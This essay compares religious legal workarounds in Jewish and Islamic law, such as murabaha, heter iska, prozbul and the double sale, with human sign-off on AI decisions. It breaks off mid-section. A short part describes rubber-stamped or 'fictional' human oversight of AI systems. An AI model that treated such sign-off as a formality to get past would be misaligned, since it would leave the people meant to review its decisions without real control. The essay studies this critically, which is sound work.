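# Religious Legal Workarounds and Human Sign-off on AI Decisions

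## The prohibitions, the workarounds and the question of human sign-off

Jewish law (halakha) and Islamic law (sharia) forbid lending at interest, and Jewish law also forbids work on the Sabbath, the day of rest from Friday evening to Saturday night. Believers have long used contracts and devices that follow the wording of these rules but still achieve much of what they seem to forbid. Jurists and scholars disagree about whether these workarounds respect the law or defeat its purpose. A similar dispute concerns decisions that an artificial intelligence (AI) system works out and a person then formally approves.

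A customer of an Islamic bank wants a car that costs 20,000. The bank buys the car and resells it to her for 21,200, payable in a year, calling the 1,200 a trading profit. A conventional bank that lent her 20,000 at 6 percent would collect the same sum on the same day. Bankers call the Islamic contract murabaha, a sale at disclosed cost plus markup. The economist Mahmoud El-Gamal, in *Islamic Finance*, notes that banks financing homes this way often base the instalments on conventional mortgage rates. He warns that competition to cut costs may leave Islamic finance distinct in form (what the documents say was done) but not in substance (who pays, bears risk or decides). Defenders answer that the bank owned the car before selling it, however briefly, and would have borne the loss if it had burned in that time.

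### Riba, ribbit and melakhah

*Riba*, the gain that Islamic law forbids, literally means "increase". The main verses on it (Qur'an 2:275–280) concern a particular practice, which Fadel (2008) reconstructs from early commentators in *Riba, Efficiency, and Prudential Regulation*. When a debt fell due, the creditor asked the debtor whether he would pay or increase the debt. A debtor who could not pay got more time but owed more. People defended this as no different from the markup that merchants charged when they first sold goods on credit. The Qur'an rejects the comparison, saying that God "has made trade lawful and forbidden riba", but it does not contest the original markup. The bank's 1,200 depends on that distinction. Under these verses, creditors may recover their capital, but they must give an insolvent debtor time, and forgiving the debt is better still.

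Statements attributed to the Prophet Muhammad widen the ban to certain exchanges of gold, silver, wheat, barley, dates and salt. Someone who trades dates for dates must trade equal quantities, hand to hand. Giving the excess is as much an offence as taking it. Loans come under the ban on separate grounds. Muslim jurists treated a loan (*qard*) as an act of charity, so a condition that benefits the lender makes it invalid. According to Nomani, classical jurists who wrote on legal method applied the concept of riba to sales and extended it to loans only by analogy. The overwhelming majority of jurists today count interest on loans as riba. In December 2002, however, an institute of al-Azhar, the Cairo seat of Sunni learning, approved fixed returns on bank deposits, and most jurists denounced the ruling.

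The modern jurist Yusuf al-Qaradawi, quoted at length in IslamOnline's *Wisdom behind prohibition of riba*, drew on the medieval theologian al-Razi to explain the ban. On this account, interest takes a person's property and gives nothing in exchange, lets people with money earn without work or commercial risk, erodes goodwill between neighbours, and allows the rich to exploit the poor. Al-Qaradawi applied the ban to low rates as well as high ones. But Fadel cites a prominent thirteenth-century jurist, Ibn 'Abd al-Salam, who could find no purpose that justified the rules of riba. His doubt complicates criticism of the workarounds, because a critic who accuses a workaround of defeating a rule's purpose has to know what that purpose is.

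Jewish law forbids interest, or *ribbit*, on loans between Jews, whatever the rate. The prohibition comes from Exodus 22:24, Leviticus 25:35–37 and Deuteronomy 23:20–21. The passages in Exodus and Leviticus concern the poor, while the one in Deuteronomy covers all lending to a "brother" and allows interest from a foreigner. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Usury* gives two traditional reasons for the ban: the prosperous ought to help the needy, at least with interest-free loans, and interest lay at the root of social ruin. The lender who takes interest breaks the rule, and so do the borrower who agrees to pay it, the guarantor, the witnesses and even the scribe who writes the deed.

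The rabbis of the Talmud, the compilation of Jewish legal debate, went further and banned whatever resembled interest, including a higher price for later payment. They called this the "dust of interest". The two systems therefore treat the car sale differently. Islamic law starts by permitting trade at a markup, while Jewish law would forbid one Jew from openly charging another an extra 1,200 for a year's delay. The Talmud softened that rule almost at once by tolerating the surcharge as long as the parties left it unspoken.

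*Melakhah* is the work that Jews may not do on the Sabbath. The command appears in both versions of the Ten Commandments. In Exodus 20:8–11 Israel rests because God rested after creating the world, and in Deuteronomy 5:14–15 it rests because God freed it from slavery, and so that its own slaves may rest. Nahmanides, in *Ramban on Deuteronomy*, held that the Sabbath has both reasons. The Bible hardly defines the forbidden work. The encyclopedia article *Sabbath*, by Graetz and Jacobs, explains that the rabbis noticed that the Sabbath command stands next to the instructions for building the Tabernacle, Israel's portable sanctuary, and inferred that the work needed to build it was forbidden on the Sabbath. They arrived at 39 classes of work, with many derivatives. Adding oil to a burning lamp, for example, counts as lighting a fire. Whether an act is forbidden does not depend on how much effort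 it takes. The nineteenth-century rabbi Samson Raphael Hirsch explained the ban as one on creative activity. He argued that by giving up the power to fashion things for one day, people acknowledge that their authority over the world is borrowed.

### Ownership, loss and causation

Workarounds for interest are possible because a ban on profit from loans still allows other ways of supplying money or goods. These arrangements differ mainly in who owns the asset and who bears the loss if it is destroyed or the venture fails.

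| Arrangement | Who owns the asset | Who bears its loss | What the supplier may receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | The borrower, who may spend the money | The borrower, who owes the full sum regardless | The sum lent and no more |
| Sale | The buyer, once the sale is complete | The buyer, from then on | The price, including a profit |
| Lease | The lessor | The lessor, in the ordinary case | Rent |
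| Deposit | The depositor | The depositor, unless the keeper is at fault | The thing itself |
| Partnership | The investor, as to the capital | The investor, wholly or in part | A share of the profit |

Whether a deal is called a lease or a sale can decide whether it is allowed, even when the money and the delay are identical. Under talmudic law, rent falls due only at the end of the lease, so a landlord may give a discount to a tenant who pays early. A purchase price falls due at the sale, so a seller may not charge a buyer more for paying late. The rabbis also considered the substance of a deal. They struck down partnerships in which an investor and a manager shared the profits but the manager alone bore the losses, reasoning that an investor who cannot lose money has made a loan.

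Whether a contract is permitted can therefore depend entirely on its clause about losses, which gives drafters a motive to write one that never takes effect. In the deed behind the *heter iska*, a Jewish contract that recasts a loan as an investment, the lender agreed to share losses. But according to the Jewish Virtual Library, the deed normally required any loss to be proved by particular evidence, most of which was unobtainable.

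Sabbath devices rely on the distinction between doing work and causing it indirectly. The verse in Exodus reads "You shall not do any melakhah" (work), and the Sages read "do" strictly. *Grama*, a chapter of the legal handbook *Peninei Halakha*, explains that biblical law therefore forbids a person to perform the work but not to cause it indirectly, which is called *grama*. In the standard example, a householder may not put out a spreading fire, but he may place jars of water in its path so that the flames burst the jars and the water puts out the fire.

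Many authorities permit grama, or indirect causation, only in cases of loss, religious duty or some other great need, though a few allow it freely. Distance and delay also matter. A man who opens a dam is considered to have done the work himself if the water acts nearby and at once, but only to have caused it if the water acts farther away or later. Delay doesn't help when the indirect method is the normal one. People who toss grain into the wind to separate the chaff, or set a pot on the fire to cook, are fully liable because that is how everyone winnows and cooks. A device that is unusual at first could therefore lose its exemption if it became the ordinary method.

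### Legal fictions and the ground between avoidance and evasion

Broadly, a legal fiction is a legal form that treats a transaction or act as something other than what it appears to be in practice. One classic account, by the English jurist Henry Maine in *Ancient Law* (1861), focuses on how a rule changes over time. Maine applied the term to any assumption that hides a change in the law, "its letter remaining unchanged, its operation being modified". In Roman courts, for example, a foreigner could plead that he was a citizen, and the other side was not allowed to deny it. This gave the court jurisdiction over him without any change to the rule that reserved the remedy for citizens. Maine thought such devices were invaluable in early societies, which wanted improvement but disliked visible change. He considered them outdated by his own time because they leave the old rule in place as "a mere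 shell" that hides a new one.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller defined a legal fiction as either a statement made with full or partial awareness that it is false, or a false statement that people recognise as useful. Stern (2017) presents this definition alongside Maine's in *The Ethics of Legal Fictions* and concludes that fictions are neither lies nor mistakes. An English court deceived nobody when it accepted the plea "Bordeaux is in London" so that it could hear a dispute from France. According to *Constitutional Fictions*, Fuller regarded fictions as scaffolding that lawyers could and should take down once it had served its purpose.

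Neither definition settles the case of the car. If the bank bought it, the sentence "the bank bought the car" is true, and Fuller's first condition is not met. On Maine's account, the answer depends on whether the ban on riba once covered such sales and has since stopped covering them without acknowledgement, and defenders reply that it never covered them. Fuller's discussion of the common lawyers' saying that husband and wife were one person is more helpful. If courts had treated the couple as one, Fuller observed, the statement would have described their legal position; it was a fiction because courts did not treat them so. By the same reasoning, a bank is an owner if the law and the contract treat it as one and make it bear an owner's losses, but its ownership is in doubt if it holds the title without any of the burdens.

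Lawyers have a separate vocabulary for judging the person who uses such a device. Avoidance is getting around a rule lawfully, and evasion is doing so unlawfully. British writers on tax were using "avoision" for the contested ground between the two by 1979, when the Institute of Economic Affairs in London published a collection of articles titled *Tax avoision*. Elana Stein Hain's *Circumventing the Law* applies all three terms to *ha'arama*, the rabbinic word for cunning use of the law. She finds that the rabbis judged each loophole by its intended result and the legal integrity of its steps, rather than accepting or rejecting loopholes as a class, and that their idea of integrity changed over the centuries. The best-known example is the sale of leavened food to a non-Jew before Passover, when Jews may not own any. The sellers expect to have the food back afterwards. Shayne (2024), reviewing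 the book, describes the difficulty: if the sale is not meant to be real, the sellers are cheating, and if it is, they might as well get rid of the food.

The usual explanation of loopholes is that legislators cannot make their words fit their purposes exactly, and clever people exploit the difference. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, the legal scholar Leo Katz objects that the devout cannot see themselves this way, because they would have to believe they were profiting from God's careless drafting. Katz is right about how they see themselves, and I think most readers of the rabbinic material would agree, but that does not make every device they accept sound.

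### Human sign-off

Human sign-off is a person's formal approval of a decision that an automated system has proposed. For example, a lender's model might recommend refusing an application, and an officer with 200 files to clear in an eight-hour day might confirm the refusal. She has under two and a half minutes for each file, but the record still shows a human decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers design AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, to ask for approval as they work, which makes ordinary users overseers as well. Lawmakers also rely on such oversight, most prominently in the European Union's AI Act.

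*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person whose act forms part of the decision from one who can only veto, modify or confirm what an otherwise autonomous process produces. An officer whose signature is required formally has the first role, since nothing takes effect without it. In practice, she may be performing only the second, or doing less than that. On this account, a person who watches and deliberately lets a decision through still counts as active, provided that she would have stopped a defective one.

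Several writers doubt that human sign-off ensures meaningful review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, but one that degrades under volume into rubber-stamping, where reviewers approve decisions without an examination that could change the result. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, complain that the phrase "human in the loop" now serves to make AI decision systems sound safe. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to exercise independent judgment.

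That name should not settle the matter in advance. A reviewer who sincerely but wrongly believes she is exercising judgment is mistaken, and a company that tells a regulator about careful reviews it knows never happened is lying. Neither the mistake nor the lie is a fiction in Fuller's sense. Sign-off is comparable to the religious workarounds in its structure, because in both a rule demands a certain kind of act, either a sale or a human decision, and the parties supply something with the right outward form. The open question is whether requiring a person to approve what a machine has in effect decided protects human authority or only its appearance.

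The real-possibility test is one way to examine both cases. An arrangement passes if the alternative outcome that its form provides for could occur in practice. For the car, that means the bank could bear the loss of a vehicle it owned. For the loan application, it means an officer could reject the model's recommendation and have that decision stand.

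## Early workarounds and their first critics

One of the oldest workarounds in Jewish law dealt with debt cancellation. Deuteronomy 15 required creditors to cancel their fellow Israelites' debts every seventh year, the sabbatical year. Verse 9 forbids lenders to refuse a poor man a loan because that year is close. By the time of Hillel, a sage of the first century BCE, lenders were refusing anyway, because lending a farmer 100 silver coins in the sixth year was in effect giving them away.

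### Hillel's prozbul

Hillel's answer was the *prozbul*, a short deed that a creditor addresses to a court. It rests on an exception that the rabbis found in Deuteronomy 15:3, which says the creditor's own hand must release whatever his brother owes him. They reasoned that once he gives his bonds to a court, the right to collect passes to the court and the claim survives the seventh year. COJS's *Sifre Deuteronomy 113* reproduces the early rabbinic commentary that derives both the exception and Hillel's deed from this verse. According to OU Torah's *3,783. Instituting the Prozbul*, the twelfth-century jurist Maimonides added that a sum a court has already awarded counts as collected.

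A creditor could therefore keep a loan collectible by delivering his bonds to the judges. Hillel let a declaration take the place of handing over the documents, as a note in Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Sheviit.10.2* explains. The creditor declares to named judges, in a named place, that he may collect every debt owed to him whenever he wishes, and the judges or witnesses sign below. The farmer can now borrow his 100 coins in the sixth year and will still owe them in the eighth.

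The deed's wording gives the judges nothing to decide. They do not examine the loan, and the creditor chooses when to collect. If the exception existed because the court had taken over the debt, very little of that reason applies to the prozbul. Its defence rests instead on the purpose of the law. Cancellation was meant to relieve the poor, but it had begun to cut them off from credit because lenders who feared it were refusing to lend, which the same chapter forbids.

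Samuel, a leading authority in third-century Babylonia, called the prozbul an arrogance of the judges and said he would abolish it if he had the power. Nahman, a judge of the next generation, by contrast wanted to protect loans even when nobody had written the deed. Maimonides wrote, in the passage that Sefaria translates, that the prozbul works only while the cancellation of debts is a rabbinic duty and would have no effect against the biblical one. On that view, the rabbis were relaxing a rule they had kept in force themselves.

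Scholars also disagree about what kind of device the prozbul is. Stein (2014), in *Rabbinic Legal Loopholes*, the dissertation from which *Circumventing the Law* grew, notes that the rabbis never called it ha'arama. The historian Solomon Zeitlin thought the two were fundamentally different, because a prozbul is a public enactment with support in scripture, whereas ha'arama is practiced by individuals when a law is ambiguous. He was willing to call the prozbul a legal fiction. Stein doubts that the distinction is so sharp, because she thinks the rabbis approved either kind of device when it served values already in the law.

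### Tithes, animals and grain

The Hebrew root of ha'arama describes the snake's cunning in Genesis, and in Proverbs it means the prudence that a young man ought to learn. Rabbinic usage kept both senses.

The clearest approved case concerns the second tithe, produce that farmers set aside in four years out of every seven. They had to eat it in Jerusalem or redeem it with money to spend there. An owner who redeemed his own produce paid a surcharge, which the rabbis calculated at 25 percent, so grain worth 100 coins cost him 125. Anyone else paid 100. The Mishnah, the collection of rabbinic law from about 200 CE, therefore allows the owner to give 100 coins to his grown son or daughter, who then redeems the tithe. A young child cannot do this, because the child's property belongs to the father. The owner also may not ask his son to redeem the grain on his behalf, since the son would then be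 acting as his agent and the surcharge would apply.

The gift had to be real, and some recipients kept it. According to the Palestinian Talmud, the earlier of the two Talmuds, people ran off with the coins. The rabbis then told owners to give away the produce instead, and the recipients ate it. So the rabbis had the owner transfer a share in the land where the produce lay, presumably because few people would enter another man's field to rob him. The thefts are good evidence that the arrangement passed the real-possibility test, at least at first, since they show that recipients could keep what they were given. Each change to the arrangement then made it less likely that they would.

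The historian Ephraim Urbach believed the rabbis were simply giving in to farmers who already dodged the surcharge. Stein finds this unconvincing, because the rabbis redesigned the procedure twice to keep it working and some of them used it themselves. She points instead to the destruction of the Temple in 70 CE. Farmers had usually travelled to Jerusalem to eat the tithe, which let them avoid the surcharge. Once they could no longer do that, they faced the surcharge every time.

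A harder case appears in the Tosefta, a companion collection to the Mishnah. A cow and her calf fall into a pit on a festival. The owner may not handle animals that day unless he means to slaughter them for the day's meals, and Leviticus 22:28 forbids him to slaughter a mother and her young on the same day. Rabbi Eliezer allowed him to lift out one, which he must slaughter, and to feed the other in the pit. Rabbi Joshua let him lift out the first in order to slaughter it, change his mind, and then, "practising cunning", lift out the second. In several versions he need not slaughter either animal. The Palestinian Talmud goes further and allows the rescue even if he never planned to slaughter one.

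The only difference between a lawful rescue and an unlawful one is a purpose that the owner announces but probably does not have. One explanation is that the rescue was lawful anyway and the owner pretended so that neighbours would not draw the wrong lesson. Stein rejects this because rabbinic concern for appearances adds restrictions, while ha'arama removes them. She suggests that the early rabbis treated intention as part of the act, something a person attaches to it much as a participant does in a ritual. But intentions are still hard to adopt on demand. Stein quotes the legal scholar Leo Katz, who says of a comparable Jesuit technique that a man who sets out to kill someone by accident has killed him on purpose.

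The same collections contain workarounds that the rabbis rejected. In one, a man asks for a loan of 100 *zuz*, equal to 25 of the larger coins called *sela*. The lender says he has no money but offers grain of that value, then buys it back for 24 sela. The borrower leaves with 24 sela and owes 25. Under the Tosefta's ruling, this is not usury but is still forbidden as a cunning way of taking it. The ban applied even though, as Stein observes, the lender may have paid no less than any other grain dealer would have, in which case the borrower lost nothing by selling to him.

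The steps taken in the grain and tithe cases were all legally valid, but the farmer was trying to avoid a loss that circumstances had forced on him, while the lender wanted a profit that the law denied him. The Palestinian Talmud gives criteria of this sort when it compares Joshua's ruling on the pit with his refusal of a device for handling dough at Passover. One rabbi explained the difference by the need to spare people's property, and another by the gravity of the prohibition, since moving an animal on a festival is less serious than baking what nobody may eat.

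Rabbis also worried about devices that nobody had yet tried. A man who had dedicated his goods to the Temple could divorce his wife, let her collect her marriage settlement from them, and then remarry her. Rabbi Eliezer required a vow at the divorce that would stop the couple from profiting in this way. A later dispute concerned leavened food that its owner had declared ownerless just before Passover. Yohanan, a third-century rabbi, forbade the food after the festival because he suspected that the owner had expected to take it back. But he allowed it if a building had collapsed on it in the meantime, since the collapse ruled out the scheme whatever the owner had intended.

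### From performed to sincere intention

Stein Hain finds that this tolerance of performed intention faded. The Babylonian Talmud, completed some two centuries or more after the Palestinian one, still allows devices that change the facts, but its rabbis were uneasy when a person's stated purpose differed from the actual one. In some passages the word ha'arama means little more than lying. Stein Hain also finds that the Babylonian editors altered older teachings so that intention and action matched. In their version of the pit case, for instance, the owner must slaughter one of the two animals.

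In a story in the same Talmud, a young scholar who wanted to inspect his fruit across a river on the Sabbath lay down on the ferry, and when it reached the other bank he explained that he had only meant to sleep. Ashi, one of the last great Babylonian rabbis, accepted this, reasoning that the prohibition was merely rabbinic and that a scholar would not go from using such a workaround to openly breaking the law. Ordinary people could not count on the same trust. Limiting the workaround to scholars is a reasonable precaution if the danger is that workarounds teach contempt for the rule, but it also gave those who administered the law an exemption from it.

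The best-known Jewish objection to following only the letter of the law came later, from Nahmanides in thirteenth-century Catalonia. Commenting on Leviticus 19:2, "You shall be holy", he argued that this general command was needed because a glutton could obey all the specific prohibitions that came before it. The Torah allows meat, wine and marital sex, so a man could indulge in them without restraint, talk as coarsely as he liked, and be "a scoundrel with the permission of the Torah". The general command forbids such excess even where no specific prohibition does.

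Nahmanides' remark was about appetite, not the prozbul or the second tithe, but he applied the same reasoning to the Sabbath. Someone could avoid every forbidden category of work and still spend the day measuring grain, hauling barrels and moving stones from house to house, while the shops stayed open and the money-changers sat at their tables. To prevent this, he argued, the Torah commands rest as well as forbidding work. He also thought that no list of rules could cover every dealing between neighbours, so in commerce people must also do "what is right and good". A defender of ha'arama can accept all of this, because the rabbis who approved the tithe device thought they were doing what was right and good for farmers, though the charge applies more strongly to the grain lender.

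### The double sale

Muslim jurists argued for centuries over an arrangement much like that grain loan, which they called *bay' al-'ina* (here, the double sale). Suppose a man needs 100 dinars. A merchant sells him a bolt of cloth for 110, payable in a year, and he takes delivery. The merchant then buys the cloth back for 100 in cash. The merchant has his cloth again, and the customer has 100 dinars and a debt of 110. A loan at 10 percent would have left both of them in the same position. Ibn 'Abbas, a companion of the Prophet, reportedly dismissed such deals as silver for silver with a piece of silk in between.

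The case matters because classical jurists, as Akram (2022) explains in *Ribā Reconstructed*, understood riba as the opposite of sale. On that understanding, two valid sales are a complete defence. Akram herself holds that the Qur'an opposes riba to charity, and she defines it as an increase on a debt that harms the borrower. Her definition would shift attention from the sale of the cloth to its effect on the customer. Habil (2007), in *The Tension between Legal Values and Formalism in Contemporary Islamic Finance*, distinguishes sales from loans by liability. A seller may charge more for credit because he is liable for defects in the goods and for claims by third parties, while a lender bears no liability. By this measure the double sale is a weak defence, since the merchant gets back the goods for which he would have been liable.

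Lubetsky, in *Losing Interest*, argues that Islamic jurists have been unusually willing to accept sales that avoid interest because they interpret rules formally. This fits some schools of Islamic law better than others. Malik and Ahmad ibn Hanbal, the founders of two of the four Sunni schools, rejected the double sale. Abu Hanifa, the founder of a third, rejected its simplest form.

### The books of devices

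Abu Hanifa's followers, the Hanafis, nevertheless produced the first books of *hiyal*, or legal devices. One is traditionally credited to Muhammad al-Shaybani, who died around 805, and al-Khassaf wrote another later in the ninth century. They read like manuals for people in difficulty, such as a man who has sworn an oath he cannot keep without ruining his household, or a seller who wants to prevent a neighbour from using his right to buy adjoining land first. The seller can keep a narrow strip along the neighbour's boundary, so that the land he sells no longer touches the neighbour's.

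The defenders of hiyal could cite scripture. In Qur'an 38:44, God tells Job, who had sworn to strike his wife, to keep his oath by hitting her with a bundle of grass. A well-known report applies more closely to trade. The Prophet's agent at the oasis of Khaybar was exchanging two measures of poor dates for one of good, which the rules of riba forbid. The Prophet told him to sell the poor dates for silver and buy the good ones with the proceeds. The agent would end up with the same dates either way, and only the form of the transaction made the second way lawful, so the instruction would be hard to explain if form never mattered.

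Even so, the Hanafis did not accept every device that formally complied with the law. Abu Hanifa would not let the merchant buy back his cloth for less before the customer had paid for it. His pupil Abu Yusuf was more tolerant, but al-Shaybani, the supposed author of the first book of devices, reportedly said that such sales weighed on his heart like mountains. Outside the school, al-Bukhari included a chapter refuting hiyal in his collection of the Prophet's sayings, the most respected in Sunni Islam. The chapter opens with the saying that actions are judged by intentions.

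It isn't clear how much money moved through these contracts. Habil cites the historian Nicholas Ray, who found little documentary evidence that hiyal played a major economic role in the medieval Islamic world. Most interest-bearing loans seem to have been openly unlawful, made either between Muslims and people of other religions or by bankers to desperate governments. The books may be better evidence of jurists' reasoning than of merchants' actual borrowing.

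### Outward terms or purpose

Al-Shafi'i, who died in 820 and founded the fourth Sunni school, gave the most careful defence of the double sale. He held that a contract valid on its face stays valid, whatever a judge suspects about the parties or knows about local habits. After the first sale the cloth belongs to the customer. The customer may sell it to any stranger for 100 dinars in cash, so al-Shafi'i saw no reason why he should not sell it back to the supplier. But if the first contract obliged him to sell it back, that condition would appear in the terms and invalidate the sale.

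Al-Shafi'i's opponents relied on a report that 'A'isha, the Prophet's widow, had condemned a companion named Zayd for such a deal, in which he bought a slave for 800 on credit and sold him back for 600. Al-Shafi'i doubted the report. If it was genuine, he argued, 'A'isha may have been objecting to the vague date of payment. He also thought that, where the two companions disagreed, analogy supported Zayd's view over hers.

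He still did not approve of the motive. He compared the matter to selling a sword to a man who intends murder. The buyer's intention is wicked, but he may never act on it, and the sale stands. In this view, judges can know only what people say and do, and must leave the rest to God. The Prophet had accepted the outward faith of people he had reason to think were hypocrites. He had also warned litigants that he ruled on what he heard, and that a man who won his brother's property by clever pleading was taking a piece of hellfire. If suspicion could void a contract, a trader who honestly bought back his own cloth a month later might lose it to an opponent who told a good story about the trader's motives, and later buyers of the cloth would face the same risk.

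Two fourteenth-century Damascus scholars, Ibn Taymiyya and his student Ibn al-Qayyim, argued against hiyal. Ibn Taymiyya wrote a treatise against marriages that couples arranged only so that the wife could divorce and return to a former husband, and he extended his criticism to hiyal in general. Ibn al-Qayyim's strongest argument was that jurists already relied on purpose and could not do without it. If one man gives another a silver coin today and receives a silver coin next year, the transfer may be a loan, which is a good deed, or a delayed exchange of silver for silver, which is riba. Because the coins change hands in the same way, only the parties' intent distinguishes the loan from the exchange.

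Ibn Taymiyya also argued that a double sale harms the customer more than an ordinary loan does, because he owes as much and has the trouble of two sales. If he has to sell the goods to a third party, as in the tawarruq that banks now offer, he usually takes a loss on them as well. Ibn Taymiyya thought it would be odd for God to forbid the smaller harm and permit the larger. Both men could accept the report about the dates, because the agent at Khaybar wanted to get rid of one kind of date and own another, whereas neither party to a double sale wants the cloth to change hands. They did not condemn every legal device. Ibn al-Qayyim listed many that he considered sound, in which people used lawful means to reach a lawful end.

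The critics' favourite warning came from the Qur'an's story of a town by the sea (7:163–166). Fish swam up to its people in plain view on the Sabbath and stayed away on other days. Some of the townspeople transgressed, others warned them, and God turned the offenders into apes. The verses do not describe the offence, but commentators said that the fishermen had set their nets or dug their pools on Friday and collected the catch on Sunday, so that nobody fished on the Sabbath itself. This added detail makes the story a direct condemnation of keeping the form of a law while defeating its purpose. However, the school of Hillel permits a similar practice in the Mishnah, allowing people to spread nets for fish on Friday afternoon and leave them to fill over the Sabbath.

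The two Damascus scholars answered al-Shafi'i's worry about judging hearts by saying that people often reveal their purpose. When a merchant and a customer settle on 100 dinars now against 110 in a year, and only then look for something to sell, their conversation is evidence of what they intend. This seems the better argument about the double sale as lenders practised it. It is much weaker in the case of the trader who bought back his cloth a month later with no prior understanding, and he is the person al-Shafi'i's rule protects. The real-possibility test would depend on whether the customer could have kept the cloth, as some of the farmers' helpers kept the coins.

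## The heter iska: interest recast as investment profit

The heter iska (roughly, "business permit"), which recasts a loan as an investment, grew out of an ordinary partnership that the Talmud regulated. From the Middle Ages on, jurists added conditions that made the investor's returns resemble a lender's. Whether the arrangement is still a partnership depends largely on whether the investor could ever lose money.

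### The talmudic partnership

In talmudic times an investor would often hand goods or cash to a trader and agree to split the profits, without settling who owned the capital or who would bear a loss. Rosensweig (2026), in *Debt, Equity, and the Tricky Case of the Iska*, explains that the sages treated half the money in such deals as a loan and half as a deposit. The trader, or manager, takes the gains and losses on the loan half, and the investor takes those on the deposit half.

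Suppose the investor hands over 1,000,000, half as a loan and half as a deposit, and the manager buys property that rises to 1,300,000. Each half has gained 150,000. The investor receives his deposit, now worth 650,000, and the 500,000 he lent, for a total of 1,150,000, and the manager keeps 150,000. If the property falls to 800,000 instead, the deposit is worth only 400,000. The investor then receives 900,000, including the repaid loan, and the manager must pay 100,000 of that from his own money. The parties may also agree on a different split, including one in which the whole sum is a deposit.

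| Arrangement | Investor receives if the property reaches 1,300,000 | Investor receives if it falls to 800,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest-free loan | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Half loan, half deposit | 1,150,000 | 900,000 |
| All deposit, before the manager's pay | 1,300,000 | 800,000 |

The manager looks after the investor's half as well as his own. If he does so for nothing because he has received a loan, his labour is a kind of interest. The Mishnah therefore requires the investor to pay him a wage, though a more favourable split of profits and losses can take its place. Hadran's *Heter Iska* translates a passage about a contract found after the death of a manager named Rav Ilish. The contract split profits and losses equally, which left him unpaid for his work. The Babylonian rabbi Rava was sure that so great a man would not have made a forbidden deal. He concluded that Ilish must have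 been entitled to half the profit while bearing a third of the loss, or to two-thirds of the profit while bearing half the loss.

Rava also ruled that the manager may not spend the loan half on himself. He said the money is called an *iska*, a business, because the investor gave it for doing business, not for drinking beer. That reasoning became awkward centuries later, when people began using the contract for household borrowing.

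### Securing the capital

An investor in such a partnership could lose money, and many people with capital wanted the safety of a lender. Baruch ben Isaac, a medieval commentator on the Talmud, used the law of agency to give them some protection. An agent who ignores his instructions must cover any loss, while the person who appointed him still shares in any gain. The investor could therefore tell the manager to lend the money only against pledges of silver and gold, knowing that he would probably look for better returns. The capital was fairly safe if the manager obeyed, and he was liable for it if he didn't. Later law even let the investor require the manager to bury the money. According to the notes to the Beth Din of America's *Shtar Iska Agreement* (2022), a standard form from a rabbinical court (*beth din*) in New York, even this requirement is valid because the manager can always avoid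 liability by obeying it.

Israel Isserlin, a leading rabbi in fifteenth-century Austria, went further. A questioner asked about Reuven, who wanted Shimon to lend out Reuven's money at interest, pay him a fixed sum and guarantee the capital almost completely. Isserlin thought he could arrange this lawfully, but he feared that looking for devices to permit dealings in interest would make the words of the Torah "a source of laughter and ridicule". He answered anyway, citing Hosea's verse that the righteous walk in God's ways and sinners stumble in them.

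Under Isserlin's plan, Reuven accepts the risk of accident, theft, misplacement and even Shimon's ordinary carelessness. Shimon is liable only for recklessness so gross that it amounts to destroying the money himself. Because Reuven bears so much of the risk, the money is a deposit, and he may charge rent for its use. The two then agree that if any capital goes missing, Shimon will be presumed reckless unless people such as the town's rabbi and cantor testify otherwise. Neither an oath nor a hundred other witnesses can overturn that presumption. Isserlin thought the rabbi and cantor would almost certainly not know what had happened.

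Both parts of the plan had precedents. The Talmud already let a lender stipulate that only two named men could testify that a debtor had repaid him. But together the two parts left Shimon with nearly all the risk in practice, even though Reuven formally bore nearly all of it.

Later jurists simplified the clause by dropping the presumption of recklessness and requiring the manager only to prove that the money was gone. Many also let any two valid witnesses replace the rabbi and cantor. David ha-Levi, a seventeenth-century commentator, accepted named witnesses only if they knew something of the manager's business. He argued that witnesses who knew nothing about it could never testify to a loss, so the investor would be taking profit without any risk.

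Some sixteenth-century rabbis tried to secure the profit in the same way as the capital. The parties would declare in advance that the money would earn a certain sum, and only the rabbi and cantor could testify that it had not. Mordechai Yafeh, a contemporary authority quoted by Rosensweig, attacked this practice. He argued that losses tend to become known, so a named witness might well hear of one, but people do not know what their neighbours earn. He called the lenders false prophets and said they might as well name one witness at the eastern end of the world and another at the western end. He had also heard of lenders who took the "profit" when they knew the borrower had earned nothing, because they believed that writing the deed made it lawful. If he was right, some lenders were already treating the contract as a formula for charging interest.

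### The oath and the fixed payment

The method that lasted requires the manager to swear a solemn oath to any profit figure he gives, or pay the investor a fixed percentage instead. This worked because observant Jews avoided swearing even to the truth. The *Shulchan Arukh*, the standard sixteenth-century code of Jewish law, repeats a tradition that King Yannai lost a thousand towns because their people swore oaths, even though they kept them. Moshe Feinstein, a leading twentieth-century American authority, thought the parties could make the oath more forbidding. In his version, the manager holds a Torah scroll in front of the congregation and calls down a curse on himself if he is lying.

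Jurists disagree about what the fixed payment is. Some regard it as the presumed profit, which the manager has declined to rebut. Others call it the price at which he buys out the investor's share, or a settlement that releases him from the duty to swear. Each explanation works only if the oath remains available. The Beth Din of America notes that if the manager had no choice but to pay the fixed sum, it "would certainly be considered interest".

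The percentage also has to be believable. A manager who pays the investor 7,000 a year on 100,000 is handing over half of a presumed profit of 14,000, so a 7 percent rate is believable only if the venture could earn 14 percent. Feinstein held that if the parties could not realistically expect more than 18 percent, the fixed rate should not exceed 9. This limit ties the payment to the business's expected profit, at least at the start, and rules out some rates that a lender could charge on an ordinary loan.

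### From Mendel of Cracow to the Israeli banks

The first standard heter iska is associated with Mendel Avigdors of Cracow, a sixteenth-century Polish scholar. J. David Bleich, an American authority on Jewish law whose chapter on interest appears on Sefaria, describes it as a contract in two stages. The manager first traded on the investor's behalf until he had earned an agreed profit. The whole sum then became a loan to the manager, who kept all further gains. In the Shulchan Arukh's example, the manager trades with 100 coins until there are 200, after which he owes the investor 200.

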